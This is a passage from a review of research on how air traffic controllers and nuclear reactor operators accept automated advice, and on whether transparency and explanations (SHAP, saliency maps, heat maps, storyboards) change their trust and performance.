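The simulation was also simpler than the job. It ran at four times normal speed, and all the aircraft stayed at one altitude, so controllers could change only headings and speeds.

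### Why controllers rejected themselves

The researchers had not expected controllers to reject a quarter of their own solutions. The controllers may have been inconsistent, solving the same conflict differently on different days. They may have distrusted machines or disliked advice from anyone, or the display may have helped them see a better solution. Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked into all three explanations in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, with 14 Swedish controllers, five experienced and nine trainees.

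To test consistency, the researchers gave each controller the same right-angle conflict four times, hidden among other scenarios. Eleven of the 14 made the same choice at least three times, turning an aircraft either behind the other one or in front of it. This is limited evidence of consistency, because someone choosing at random would do the same 62.5% of the time, which is about nine people in 14. Controllers were less consistent about details, and only three always turned one particular aircraft to the right. Some also described their habits wrongly. Seven consistently had aircraft A pass behind B, but nobody chose that solution when asked which they preferred.

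A controller might no longer choose her earlier solution, because the manual runs always came first and she may have learned a better one since. Westin and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the Shannon advisories were averages of a controller's repeated solutions rather than exact copies. For both reasons, the gap of 18 percentage points between a controller's own solutions and those of colleagues may understate the effect of disagreement.

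The test for distrust of machines was inconclusive. The five experienced controllers were sometimes told that the advice came from a controller and sometimes that it came from automation. They accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, including some they did not agree with, so acceptance could barely differ between the two sources. In a questionnaire, they rated the human's solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although both sources' solutions were identical.

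The nine trainees used two versions of the display, one of which showed more clearly where the conflicting traffic was. They said this version made the advice much easier to understand, but they did not accept the advice more often with it. They accepted 14 of 18 advisories that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that did not. Westin and colleagues treat this as a replication of the Shannon result, but a difference of two advisories could easily be due to chance.

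Inconsistency is therefore the best-supported explanation, though nobody has shown that it accounts for the whole 25%. The figure is still a useful benchmark for designers. Controllers rejected a quarter of the solutions they had once chosen themselves, so a similar rejection rate for a tool doesn't show that its advice is bad or that its display needs more explanation.

### When the machine takes over the decision

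Controllers might also object to a machine making the decision, whatever it decides. Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011), in *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, start by observing that controllers are very selective about automated help. In 2012 they described a "tipping point" at which acceptance falls because the decision moves from the controller to the machine. On this view, controllers may welcome a tool that finds conflicts or lists options but resist one that chooses for them, even if it chooses well.

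Bekier, in *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, found the tipping point at the same level among people who were not controllers, so professional pride or fear of losing a job is a less likely cause. The quality, functions and user-friendliness of the automation helped predict acceptance among controllers but added very little to the prediction for non-controllers. The tipping point can also move. *Altering user' acceptance of automation through prior automation exposure* (2017) reports that 40 people trained on an air traffic control program became less willing to accept high levels of automation after doing an exercise with automated help. A short trial may therefore put people off.

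*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) cites studies from several fields in which acceptance fell as automation gained authority. The same researchers tested for this pattern in their Shannon experiment. In some runs an advisory took effect only if the controller accepted it, and in others it took effect after 15 seconds unless the controller rejected it. They found no difference between the two conditions, but controllers usually answered within five or six seconds, so they seldom waited long enough for the conditions to differ.

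Loss of authority cannot explain why controllers preferred their own solutions to their colleagues', since they had the same authority over both. But loss of authority may explain why they resist a whole system. Westin distinguishes accepting one piece of advice from accepting the system that produces it, and notes that research had not yet established a link between the two. A controller could accept most of a tool's advisories and still want her employer to remove the tool.

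### How MAHALO built personal advice

MAHALO, a later European project that ended in 2022, studied whether designers should build AI that works as the controller does or AI that she can understand. The second option depends on transparency, meaning how much the display shows about what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, set out the possible combinations of the two. For example, a tool might do something strange but let the controller see why, or do the right thing without making its reasons visible.

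*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports experiments in which controllers in Italy and Sweden first solved 36 conflicts each by hand (six scenarios repeated six times). The researchers then built three sources of advice.

The group model was a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers. Its input was a small picture of the Solution Space Diagram, a display that marks the headings and speeds that would bring an aircraft into conflict. It was trained to predict which aircraft the controllers would turn and by how much, in steps of about 5 degrees.

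The MAHALO researchers meant to produce the personal advice by training a separate network on each controller's solutions. An earlier study had done this with 12 novices, and its predictions were better for those who were more consistent. But the MAHALO networks did not learn well enough from so few examples, a difficulty foreseen in *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2021). The researchers instead looked for patterns in each controller's six solutions to the same conflict and built a personal model from them. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, a summary that Bonelli, Borst and colleagues wrote before the second simulation was over, had described the personal advice as exact replays of the controller's solutions. In either case, MAHALO tested what effects personal advice might have, not whether a machine could learn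 to give it.

The third model used no data from controllers. It learned by trial and error to adjust a conventional conflict-solving algorithm so that aircraft stayed apart with as little detour as possible. The researchers called its advice optimal.

### How many controllers took part

Bonelli and colleagues report 20 controllers in the first simulation and 16 in the second, while Cocchioni and colleagues report 35 in their abstract and 36 in their text. The results paper, whose figures apply to the findings, reports that 34 took part and that faulty data for two of them left 32 in the analysis, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

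Judging by the training data, 36 people probably completed the manual session and two of them did not take part in the main experiment. The Italian group model used 720 solutions, 36 from each of 20 controllers. The model for Sweden used 1,296 solutions from both countries, 36 from each of 36 controllers. The figure of 35 fits neither stage and may be a mistake.

### What happened in the two simulations

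Four to six weeks after the manual session, the controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a turn whenever it found a conflict. They were far more experienced than the Shannon group, averaging 21 years in Italy and 16.5 in Sweden. Each controller saw two conflicts nine times, once for every combination of the three kinds of advice and three levels of transparency. The simplest display showed only the proposed heading. The next added the Solution Space Diagram, and the third also included text explaining the solution and giving the separation it aimed for.

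Controllers could accept the turn, adjust the heading by a few degrees, change the direction of the turn, or change the aircraft's altitude. Only the Swedish controllers could reject the advice outright. Controllers then rated how much they agreed with the advice and whether the system had solved the conflict as they would have.

| | Italy, conflict A | Italy, conflict B | Sweden, conflict A | Sweden, conflict B |
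|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Highest for optimal | Depended on the display | Higher for personal and optimal than for group | Higher for personal and group than for optimal |
| Usually accepted unchanged | Optimal | No clear difference | Personal | Personal and group |
| Rated most like own solution | Optimal | No clear difference | Personal and optimal | Personal and group |
| Workload | No clear difference | Rose as the match fell | No clear difference | No clear difference |

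For conflict A, the Italian controllers preferred the optimal advice to the personal advice, but they also rated the optimal advice as more like their own solutions. Each personal model was based on only six solutions, and most controllers had varied their choices across those six. The "personal" advice for this conflict therefore does not seem to have matched the controllers' own solutions. Its poor reception is weak evidence about how controllers respond to advice that does match, so the result need not contradict the Shannon experiment.

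In each of the three conflicts with a clear result, controllers agreed most with the advice they considered most like their own solutions. This is only weak support for strategic conformance, because they gave both ratings during the same pause and the questions are similar. A controller who likes a solution may be inclined to say she would have chosen it.

"Optimal" also meant different things in the two countries. In Italy, the optimal advice came early, with a target separation of about 7 nautical miles. In Sweden, it came more than a minute later, with a target of about 10.5, over twice the usual minimum. Comparing the countries is therefore weak evidence of whether Italians and Swedes respond differently to AI.

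Workload differed between kinds of advice in only one of the four conflicts, and the gap between personal and optimal advice there was not significant. MAHALO therefore gives little reason to expect that personal advice would let a controller handle more traffic.

### Why more transparency did not bring more acceptance

Showing controllers more of the reasoning behind the advice had no overall effect on how they responded, and any tendency was toward worse responses. The researchers had expected better ones. For conflict B in Italy, agreement with the group advice rose as the display showed more of the reasoning, while agreement with the personal and optimal advice fell. Later trials varied only the explanations.

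Westin and colleagues think this happened because the added information let controllers compare the advice with their own preferences. Suppose a tool aims for 7 miles of separation. A controller who prefers 7 miles can see that the advice suits her, while one who prefers 10 can see that it doesn't and may change it. If the tool had shown only the proposed heading, both might have accepted it.

To check this, the researchers split the controllers in each simulation into two halves by how close their usual separation was to the one the optimal advice aimed for. With the fullest display in conflict B, the closer half of the Italian controllers typically left the planned separation unchanged, while the other half typically changed it by 2.6 miles. Across the study, the closer half tended to respond more favourably. Seven measures, four conflicts and three displays gave 84 possible comparisons.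 Eleven were significant, compared with about four expected by chance, and one of the eleven was in the opposite direction. The pattern is plausible, but it needs a new experiment designed to test it.

*Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's CORDIS summary of the project, concludes that transparency should raise acceptance of good advice and lower acceptance of bad advice. An experimenter who counts only acceptances would record the second effect as a failure, even though calibrated trust requires it.

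Cocchioni and colleagues go further and conclude that controllers do not need transparency as long as the system does the right thing, but the results do not support this. Each analysis included 14 or 18 controllers, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from transparency. A controller also has to know that the system is doing the right thing, and in the real world no experimenter has checked the advice beforehand.

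### Advice that repeats a controller's mistakes

A tool that copies a controller well will copy her bad habits too. If she leaves too little margin when one aircraft is climbing, a model trained on her work will propose the same margin, and she will probably accept it because it looks right. In the earlier example, the expert got 50 cases wrong. The independent aid was right in 45 of them, so their disagreement could have alerted the expert, whereas a perfect copy of the expert would have repeated all 50 errors.

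Westin warns that personalised systems can gain acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform. That could leave controllers' trust poorly calibrated.

Personalised advice may also narrow what controllers do. The MAHALO advisories always turned one aircraft, so they did not fit controllers who prefer to turn both, and CORDIS notes that such advice may steer people towards the system's way of solving the problem. Personalised advice could also make teamwork harder, because controllers who hand traffic to each other need to understand what a colleague was doing, and that is easier when everyone works in a similar way.

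Westin and colleagues concede that matching advice will sometimes reproduce human errors, and propose using it mainly when a tool is new. Once controllers trust the tool, its advice could gradually move away from their habits and towards better solutions. Their experiments did not test this, and a controller who learned to trust the tool while it agreed with her would have little evidence of whether it is right when it disagrees.

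Cocchioni and colleagues recommend partial rather than full personalisation. The system would look for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences where this is safe and appropriate, and explain any advice that goes against those preferences. They also want designers to check personalised systems against ordinary performance targets, which would catch some bad habits if the targets cover safety margins as well as delays. The preferred separation between aircraft is the most promising thing to adjust, because a controller could choose a larger margin than the minimum without the tool copying everything else she does. Work on imitation continues. *Towards conformal automation in air traffic control* (Guleria, Pham and colleagues, 2024) uses behaviour cloning, which trains a model to reproduce recorded decisions.

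The recommendation to explain disagreements is reasonable, but MAHALO offers little evidence that explanations would persuade controllers. Those whose preferences differed from the optimal advice generally responded less favourably when they saw more information about it. The text they read gave the system's target separation but did not compare it with their own solution. Westin and colleagues identify that comparison as the next step, so that a controller who prefers 10 miles could see why the system recommends 7.

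## 2020 to 2026: Explanations for air traffic controllers

MAHALO's text panel described what a solution was meant to achieve, but not how the model had reached it. Other projects tried to show controllers more of the reasoning, partly because regulators want AI tools in aviation to be explainable. A learned model contains no list of reasons to display, so the explanation has to come from a separate method, and the controller depends on both that method and the model.

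### Accounts fitted afterwards

Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, identify which inputs mattered by changing them and recording how the output changes. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one case, runs them through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP takes the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction and divides it among the inputs.

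Suppose a model's average prediction for take-off delay is 10 minutes. It predicts 16 minutes when given only a nearby storm, 14 when given only crowded taxiways, and 24 when given both. The storm adds 6 minutes if we count it first and 10 if we count it second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 8 minutes. Crowding adds 4 or 8 minutes, so SHAP assigns it 6. Together they account for the 14 minutes above the average prediction. These numbers explain the model's prediction, not what causes delays at the airport. If the model has learned a false connection between delays and a particular airline, SHAP may show that the airline affected the prediction, but not that the connection is false.

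A European project called ARTIMATION tried both methods, and a third called DALEX, on predictions of take-off delays. Air traffic control officers (ATCOs) saw bar charts in which red bars showed factors that lengthened the predicted delay and green bars showed factors that shortened it. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the controllers preferred DALEX's charts but criticised all three methods because the charts did not convey why the chosen factors mattered to their work.

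Developers can also train a second, simpler model to imitate the first. Another European project, TAPAS, used a decision tree for this, which is a series of questions that a person can follow. Suppose the tree makes the same choice as the original network in 95 cases out of 100. In the other five, its explanation is for a decision the network did not make. Its explanations may also be misleading in the 95 cases where the two agree. For example, the tree might delay a flight because a sector is full, while the network delays it because of the time of day, and the sector is usually full at that time. The two models would disagree on a day when the sector was unexpectedly empty then.

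### What a saliency map measures

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) tried to explain an agent that learns by trial and error. The agent steered one simulated aircraft across a 40-by-40-nautical-mile square with a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step it could turn the aircraft 5 degrees left or right, or keep its heading. It lost 200 points for entering the zone and gained up to 200 for reaching the target. A neural network learned to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward for taking action a in situation s, and the trained agent took the action with the highest estimate.

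The explanation was a saliency map, which is a bar chart of this quantity for each input:

saliency = ∂Q_max / ∂s

This measure is how much the highest estimate changes when the input changes very slightly. The bars for the no-fly zone's coordinates were tallest when the aircraft flew near the zone, and the bar for the target was tallest towards the end. Mehmeti and colleagues conclude that the agent put safety first and then turned to reaching its goal.

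The formula doesn't quite support this, because it measures what affects the highest estimate, which may differ from what affects the choice. Suppose the estimates are 50 for a left turn and 48 for flying straight on. If a small change in one input adds 10 to both, that input has a tall bar, but the agent still turns left and the gap between the estimates is still 2. To explain the turn, the chart would have to show what changes that gap.

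The no-fly zone also seems to have stayed in the same place throughout training. If so, its coordinates never changed, and a tall bar for them cannot show that the agent had learned to keep track of the zone. The agent may have learned only to avoid the middle of the square. Mehmeti and colleagues present the method as preliminary and report no test with controllers, who could not easily have noticed either problem from the chart.

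### Agents whose steps can be read

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Mallard, an agent that solves conflicts by choosing from a ranked library of strategies. Mallard records how it classified each conflict, which strategy it selected and how the aircraft's plans changed as a result, so its reasoning does not need to be reconstructed afterwards. The proposed display would let a controller scroll back through this record and inspect the conditions that start and end each planned action.

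This explanation comes from the plan the agent carries out, so it can't differ from the decision the way an imitation can. A controller may still not have time to read it. The explanation may also accurately show that the agent chose a poor strategy, which can help her decide when to overrule the agent.

### ARTIMATION's three displays

ARTIMATION's main trial used a genetic algorithm, which is not a learned model, to resolve conflicts between aircraft. The algorithm starts with many candidate solutions, each a set of flight paths for all the aircraft. It scores them on how long any conflict lasts, how far the aircraft fly and how many instructions the controller has to give. It then keeps mostly the better candidates, alters and combines them, and repeats the process. The algorithm is still a black box to a controller who sees only the winning solution.

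The researchers compared three displays of that solution. The one they called the black box showed only the new flight paths, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heat map added green areas where the algorithm had found safe paths and red areas where paths led to conflict, so a controller could see how long she could wait before turning an aircraft. The storyboard showed the solution as a series of pictures, along with what the controller would have to do if she delayed until the last moment. It could also include a less efficient alternative.

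Fennedy and colleagues argue that these are levels of transparency, not explanation, because people who are shown more information do not necessarily understand more. For instance, the heat map shows which paths are safe but not why the algorithm selected one safe path over another.

*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) reports the full trial. The abstract lists 10 experts and 11 students, but the method section and interview results point to 11 experts and 10 students, which is probably right. Seven of the experts were instructors, and four were former controllers who had moved into research or training. The students were about to leave their training centre for their first postings.

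Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic leading to a conflict. They then studied the proposed solution for up to a minute, drew the solution they would use, and answered questions. Each person saw three conflicts with each display, the first as a warm-up. The researchers also recorded brain activity with a headset.

An earlier paper on the same trial, *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022), gives average ratings from nine of the experts, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

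| Statement | Solution only | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the system proposed it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the system proposed it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
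| I would like to use the tool in future | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |

The ratings for understanding why are the strongest evidence against the heat map and storyboard, which were meant to convey the reasons for a solution. The experts thought they understood those reasons just as well without the displays. In the hard conflicts, where reasons might have helped most, the three average ratings were identical.

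The 2022 paper concludes that more explanation increased trust and awareness of the situation, although the full analysis found no significant difference in trust between the displays. The conclusion is based on differences of about a third of a point or less among nine people.

### Where experts and students differed

Students rated their trust, their own understanding and the tool's acceptability higher than experts did. Experts found the solution-only display significantly more acceptable than the other two, while students' ratings did not differ significantly between displays. In the interviews, all 11 experts and six students preferred to see only the solution, while three students preferred the heat map and one the storyboard.

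Hurter and colleagues suggest that experts assumed their own solution was better unless the proposal was shown to be better, whereas students gave the two equal weight. That fits Tseng and Fogg's view that people who know a subject judge a computer more strictly. It is unknown whether the experts were right to be strict. The participants drew their own solutions, but the published performance measures are ratings of whether the tool would help them work faster or more accurately.

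The brain recordings suggest a different pattern. The researchers used the difference in activity between the left and right sides of the front of the brain to calculate an index of how strongly a person is drawn to something. Experts scored highest with the storyboard and students with the heat map. Hurter and colleagues propose that the experts' immediate reaction to the storyboard was more favorable than their considered opinion. None of the differences reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (the experts' had a p-value of 0.088), so this explanation is only a guess, though one worth testing.

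Experts said they preferred the plain solution because they could decide faster. One remarked that controllers have "one second to understand the proposal by a tool". But the trial gave them at least 30 seconds with every display and no other traffic to handle, so their answers are predictions about working under pressure. The predictions are probably good, since the experts knew the job, but nobody measured how much time the explanations would add.

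Some complaints were about the visual design, so the experts might have responded better to a different one. The heat map covered other information on the radar screen, and it used red, which in a control room means the controller must act at once. The solution-only display also looked more like the tools the experts already knew.

The experts did want one explanation that none of the displays contained. They sometimes solve a conflict by moving several aircraft a little, so that no single flight has a long detour, and they were unsure which factors the algorithm used when it moved fewer. The algorithm penalizes every instruction. An instructor could explain this in a minute, and it would help them predict the tool's advice in every later conflict, which a picture of one conflict does not. Hurter and colleagues recommend using explanations mainly in training and debriefing, with a simple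 display and optional detail during live work.

### TAPAS and its claims of acceptance

Valle, Lema and colleagues describe in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* how TAPAS used explanations differently for two jobs. The first was flow management. On the day before the flights, staff look for sectors that will have too much traffic and delay some aircraft on the ground. A neural network chose the delays, and the imitation tree supplied reasons for them.

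Staff from ENAIRE, Spain's air navigation service, tried the system over three days. They found the explanations appropriate but sometimes hard to access, and thought that much of the detail belonged in certification and training. They also wanted to see how a set of delays affected a sector, but the tree explained decisions one flight at a time. They pointed out that they already trusted one black box, EUROCONTROL's CASA program. It assigns delays without explaining them, and they accept it because it solves the problem.

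The second job was solving conflicts within the next 10 minutes. The designers included no component to explain the network. Instead, they showed controllers tables listing the aircraft involved, the separation they would lose, when they would be closest, and the possible instructions ranked by how likely each was to work. A controller can compare most of this with the radar. The tables help her judge whether the network's choice is good, but they don't explain how the network made it.

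José Manuel Cordero, the coordinator of the TAPAS project, says in CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software* that the trials "indicated impressive user acceptance". The article gives no figures to support this assessment of his own project. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which funded TAPAS, also reports that the flow-management trial confirmed explainability as a key element in trust.

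In his slides, *Explainability and Trust*, Cordero argues that trust matters more to operators than explanations do. He says many decisions are self-explanatory, and others are too complex to explain in real time. He still thinks explanations are necessary to build trust beforehand, mainly during certification and training. If he is right, a trial that gives controllers a single afternoon with a new tool and its explanations may be testing the explanations at the wrong time.

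### When controllers want reasons

Fennedy and colleagues thought these projects should have asked whether controllers needed explanations before designing any. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries, with an average of 7.8 years' experience, in video calls lasting 2 to 3.5 hours. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI detected a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. They then considered 11 goals they might have and said for each whether they would want an explanation.

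| The controller's goal | Wanted an explanation, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Write a report on what she did and why | 8 |
| Tell a supervisor why an action is the safest | 7 |
| Find out why two similar conflicts got different advice | 6 |
| Learn new strategies from the AI | 6 |
| Resolve a disagreement with the AI | 4 |
| Improve the advice by changing it slightly | 4 |
| Weigh the effect on another sector | 4 |
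| Decide whether to trust an unfamiliar system | 1, and 2 more on demand |
| Follow advice that matches her own plan | 0, and 1 on demand |
| Check that the advice is safe | Strong demand |
| Find out whether the AI is biased towards some aircraft | Strong demand |

The controllers agreed most about needing explanations for reports, but when they ranked the goals, they put reports and talking to supervisors last because neither affects live traffic. They ranked safety first. The differences in ranking were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with eight people.

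The controllers may also have had in mind help with defending a decision, rather than an account of how the AI reasons. Two of them liked the idea that it could word a report in a way that protected them, and another suggested that it could cite the relevant regulations. A report written to protect a controller need not describe what she was thinking at the time, just as a decision tree trained to imitate a neural network need not describe what the network did.

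Understandably, no controller insisted on an explanation when the advice matched her own plan. However, the advice and the plan can also match because the controller and the tool have both missed the same aircraft. A list of the aircraft the tool had included in its calculations would reveal the mistake, but a controller would be unlikely to ask for it when the advice looked right.

The answers about trusting a new system suggest that explanations may not win over sceptics. Five of the eight saw no need for explanations, and one said that a person who distrusts the AI will doubt its explanation too. That doubt is reasonable if the same system produces both the advice and the explanation. A record of correct advice would be better evidence, as the flow managers' trust in CASA suggests.

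Several controllers wanted to control when an explanation appeared. One proposed a "Why?" button that would display a short text or highlight the relevant traffic. When the controller and the system disagree, Fennedy and colleagues recommend explaining why the system did not choose the controller's option. Westin and colleagues wanted to add the same comparison after MAHALO.

These findings are preliminary, as Fennedy and colleagues acknowledge. No participant used a tool or saw an explanation from one. People are not always good at predicting what they will need, and a controller who says in an interview that she would ignore an explanation might look at it when an advisory surprises her.

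### Reasons about traffic and reasons about software

Zou and Borst (2026), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, asked controllers and drone experts what information they would want from a system that routes drones around airports. Judging by the published statistics, each group had 12 people. Both groups rated information about what a route would do, such as how close it would bring a drone to other aircraft, as more useful than information about how the algorithm had searched for it. One controller wanted to know the reason for a route and its disadvantages, but added, "I don't think how it finds this route is useful".

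The exception was a scenario in which the system failed to find a route. Information about its inner workings was more valuable in that case, since a controller with no solution to inspect may want to know what went wrong. This survey also involved no live traffic, but it suggests that the same display should not be used both when the system finds a route and when it fails. It also suggests that the saliency maps and imitation trees may be more useful to people investigating a failure than to the controller handling it.

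### Hawk and Falcon

Project Bluebird, the British programme, had controllers watch two agents direct simulated traffic. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports the first findings. Neither agent is a learned model. Hawk follows rules and decides only on the next instruction. Falcon searches for the best plan. It finds the most efficient route for an aircraft entering the sector, identifies the traffic in its way and any other aircraft affecting that traffic, and then plans for all of them together.

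The display circled the relevant aircraft, meaning those that limited what the agent could safely do with the flight in question. For Falcon, it also drew the plans for all the aircraft involved. The researchers chose circles and plans after talking to controllers, who already think in these terms. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (2026), which deals with the simulator used to test such agents, warns that which aircraft are relevant depends on the agent, so developers have to check for each one that the circles mark the aircraft that actually informed its decision.

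The circles helped controllers find mistakes. Hawk marked one aircraft as relevant because another was catching up from behind, but the second aircraft was only 12 knots faster. At that rate the gap closes by one mile every five minutes, and the controllers said the marked aircraft "was never really relevant traffic". They could tell from this that Hawk was too cautious about slow catch-ups in general, and could expect it to repeat the mistake.

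Falcon's fuller display was harder to follow than Hawk's. Controllers saw the benefit of complete plans, but one said "it is a lot to interpret". It is unclear whether the extra information caused the difficulty, because what Falcon does is also more complicated than what Hawk does.

Understanding an agent did not make the controllers trust it. They often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling. Hawk, for example, kept giving headings to an aircraft that a competent controller would already have returned to its own navigation. The aircraft was in no danger, but the controllers called this "over controlling". Each time an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, the controllers' opinion of it got worse. Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent can be transparent and safe and still not be trusted if it doesn't work to professional standards.

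Some of those standards are matters of taste, as the differences between British watches showed. But planning early and giving few instructions also leaves a controller more time when something goes wrong, so an agent that doesn't work this way may deserve less trust even if it has never let two aircraft lose separation.

The sessions were formative, meaning they were intended to improve the design. Controllers thought aloud as they watched, but Procter and colleagues do not say how many took part. They did not compare the agents with the same agents shown without circles and plans. The quotations are good evidence that controllers can use such a display to diagnose an agent, but not of how often they would diagnose it correctly.

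### Whether explanations make wrong advice more convincing

An explanation might persuade a controller to accept advice she should have rejected. Suppose 90 of a tool's 100 advisories are correct. Without explanations, controllers accept 80% of the correct advisories and 30% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% and 60%. The number of wrong advisories they accept doubles from 3 to 6, even though the rise in total acceptance, from 75 to 87, looks like a success.

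Laboratory studies have found this pattern. In a much-cited experiment that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, people recruited online judged the tone of reviews or answered questions from a law-school entrance test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong, and did not make their final decisions more accurate.

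Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported on five studies in which 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation was easy to check. People seem to check advice when doing so takes little effort, and to accept it without checking otherwise. By this reasoning, a line on the radar showing the predicted separation should help a controller catch a bad advisory, while a chart of saliency values would not and might only make the advice look more scientific.

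These participants were not licensed operators, so their results may not apply to people who are. A controller knows far more about traffic than a member of the public knows about law-school questions, so a bad explanation might make her suspicious, but she also has less time to read it.

The trials with controllers do not show whether explanations change how often people accept wrong advice. ARTIMATION and MAHALO both varied how much the display showed, but neither reports this comparison for deliberately wrong advice. Metzger and Parasuraman showed that an inaccurate aid can mislead experienced controllers, but they did not vary explanations. Some ARTIMATION participants said that controllers who trusted the tool enough might carry out its suggestions without checking them. Others, more often students, said that a proposal different from their own made them doubt their own solution.

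A proper test would need to be larger than any of these trials. If explanations raised acceptance of wrong advice from 30% to 50%, and each controller judged one wrong advisory, researchers would need about 93 controllers with explanations and 93 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving each controller several wrong advisories would reduce that number, but the controllers might then justifiably stop trusting the tool.

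## 2020 to 2026: What reactor operators are shown of the machine's reasoning

Most of the trials with air traffic controllers showed one person one conflict at a time. Nuclear experiments can be more realistic, because a full-scope simulator reproduces the control room and the plant behind it, and a licensed crew can work through a fault on it together. But few crews are available, and nearly all of these experiments tested conventional automation instead of AI.

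Many of these experiments took place in Halden, Norway. IFE, the Norwegian institute that runs the laboratory there, says that the lab has three full-scope simulators and that researchers watch from a gallery while professional crews operate the simulated plant. The NRC counts these experiments and operators' training records among its main sources of data on licensed operators. For data on novices, it has used laboratory studies from outside the nuclear field.

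### Making small automatic devices visible

A nuclear plant has many automatic devices that act on individual components. Some keep a temperature or pressure steady. Interlocks block dangerous operator actions, and automatic programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order. If an interlock stops a pump from starting and the screen does not show this, an operator who presses "start" sees only that nothing happens and may think the pump is faulty.

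*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three simulator experiments with licensed crews. In two of them, displays showed what automated devices were doing, and the crews appeared to benefit as expected. In the other, a program carried out whole procedures and dedicated displays showed its activity, but the expected benefits did not appear.

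That last experiment seems to be one from 2009. *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (Johnsen, 2011) reproduces slides in which Jamieson described what is probably the same program. The program brought the plant from a cold start to 50% power. One display showed its status and planned activities as circles, and another divided the start-up procedure into sectors. When a problem arose, the program paused and kept the plant as it was until an operator dealt with it and pressed "Continue".

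Overall, crews performed their tasks about as well with the program as without it, but they were worse at detection. The displays increased their trust in the automation. Operators said the displays gave a good overview and helped them predict what would happen, but they found the strategy unclear when the program paused and wanted more control over the program.

This is one of the few results on licensed reactor operators' trust. Trust rose in an experiment in which automation made detection worse. The slides give no figures for either effect, so it is unclear whether the operators who trusted the program most were also the ones who missed things.

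Several factors may explain why transparency helped with small devices but not with this program. A display of an interlock gives operators information they already want, next to the component it concerns. The program's displays described a plan for the whole plant, which takes longer to read. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) cites the 2009 experiment as evidence that showing operators more can overload them and distract them from their main tasks. According to *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), the crews had also never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant. The same experiment varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity, so the effect of transparency is hard to isolate.

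### The harder they fall

Human-factors researchers often expect more automation to help people while it works but make them perform worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, because taller trees fall harder. Their earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies supported it. With more automation, people did routine tasks better and had a lower workload, but they knew less about the state of the system (poorer situation awareness) and performed worse when the automation failed.

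In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that this evidence can guide the design of a real plant. Only four of the 18 studies used participants who weren't students. So they reanalysed four older experiments from nuclear simulators and concluded that the expected pattern was mostly missing.

One of these, from 1998, compared six realistic scenarios that two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified as having high or low levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce this classification from records of how many automatic devices had been active and for how long, and found that almost any classification was possible. For example, a scenario with 20 brief automatic actions is more automated by count than one with five long actions, but less automated by duration. Sheridan's ten levels work for a single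 tool that proposes or carries out one decision, but a plant has hundreds of devices at different levels at once.

Jamieson and Skraaning also searched the 2009 experiment for moments when a crew lost track of the plant. A process expert had pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to fall "out of the loop", and the researchers combined these button presses with performance data, video, simulator logs and interviews. They found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the crew had kept up. After specialists examined the 17, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. This is hard to reconcile with the poorer detection that Jamieson had reported in 2011, if both accounts describe the same experiment.

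The remaining two experiments, both from 2002, tested computerised procedure systems. These systems can display the steps of a procedure, check whether the plant meets the conditions for each step and, with more automation, carry out steps themselves.

| | French simulator | Halden simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Mostly engineers, working alone | Eight licensed crews |
| Routine performance | More efficient with automated procedures | Not measured |
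| Performance during a fault | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Situation awareness | No clear effect | Rose with more automation |
| Workload | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Operators' own rating of being out of the loop | Not reported | Worse with more automation |

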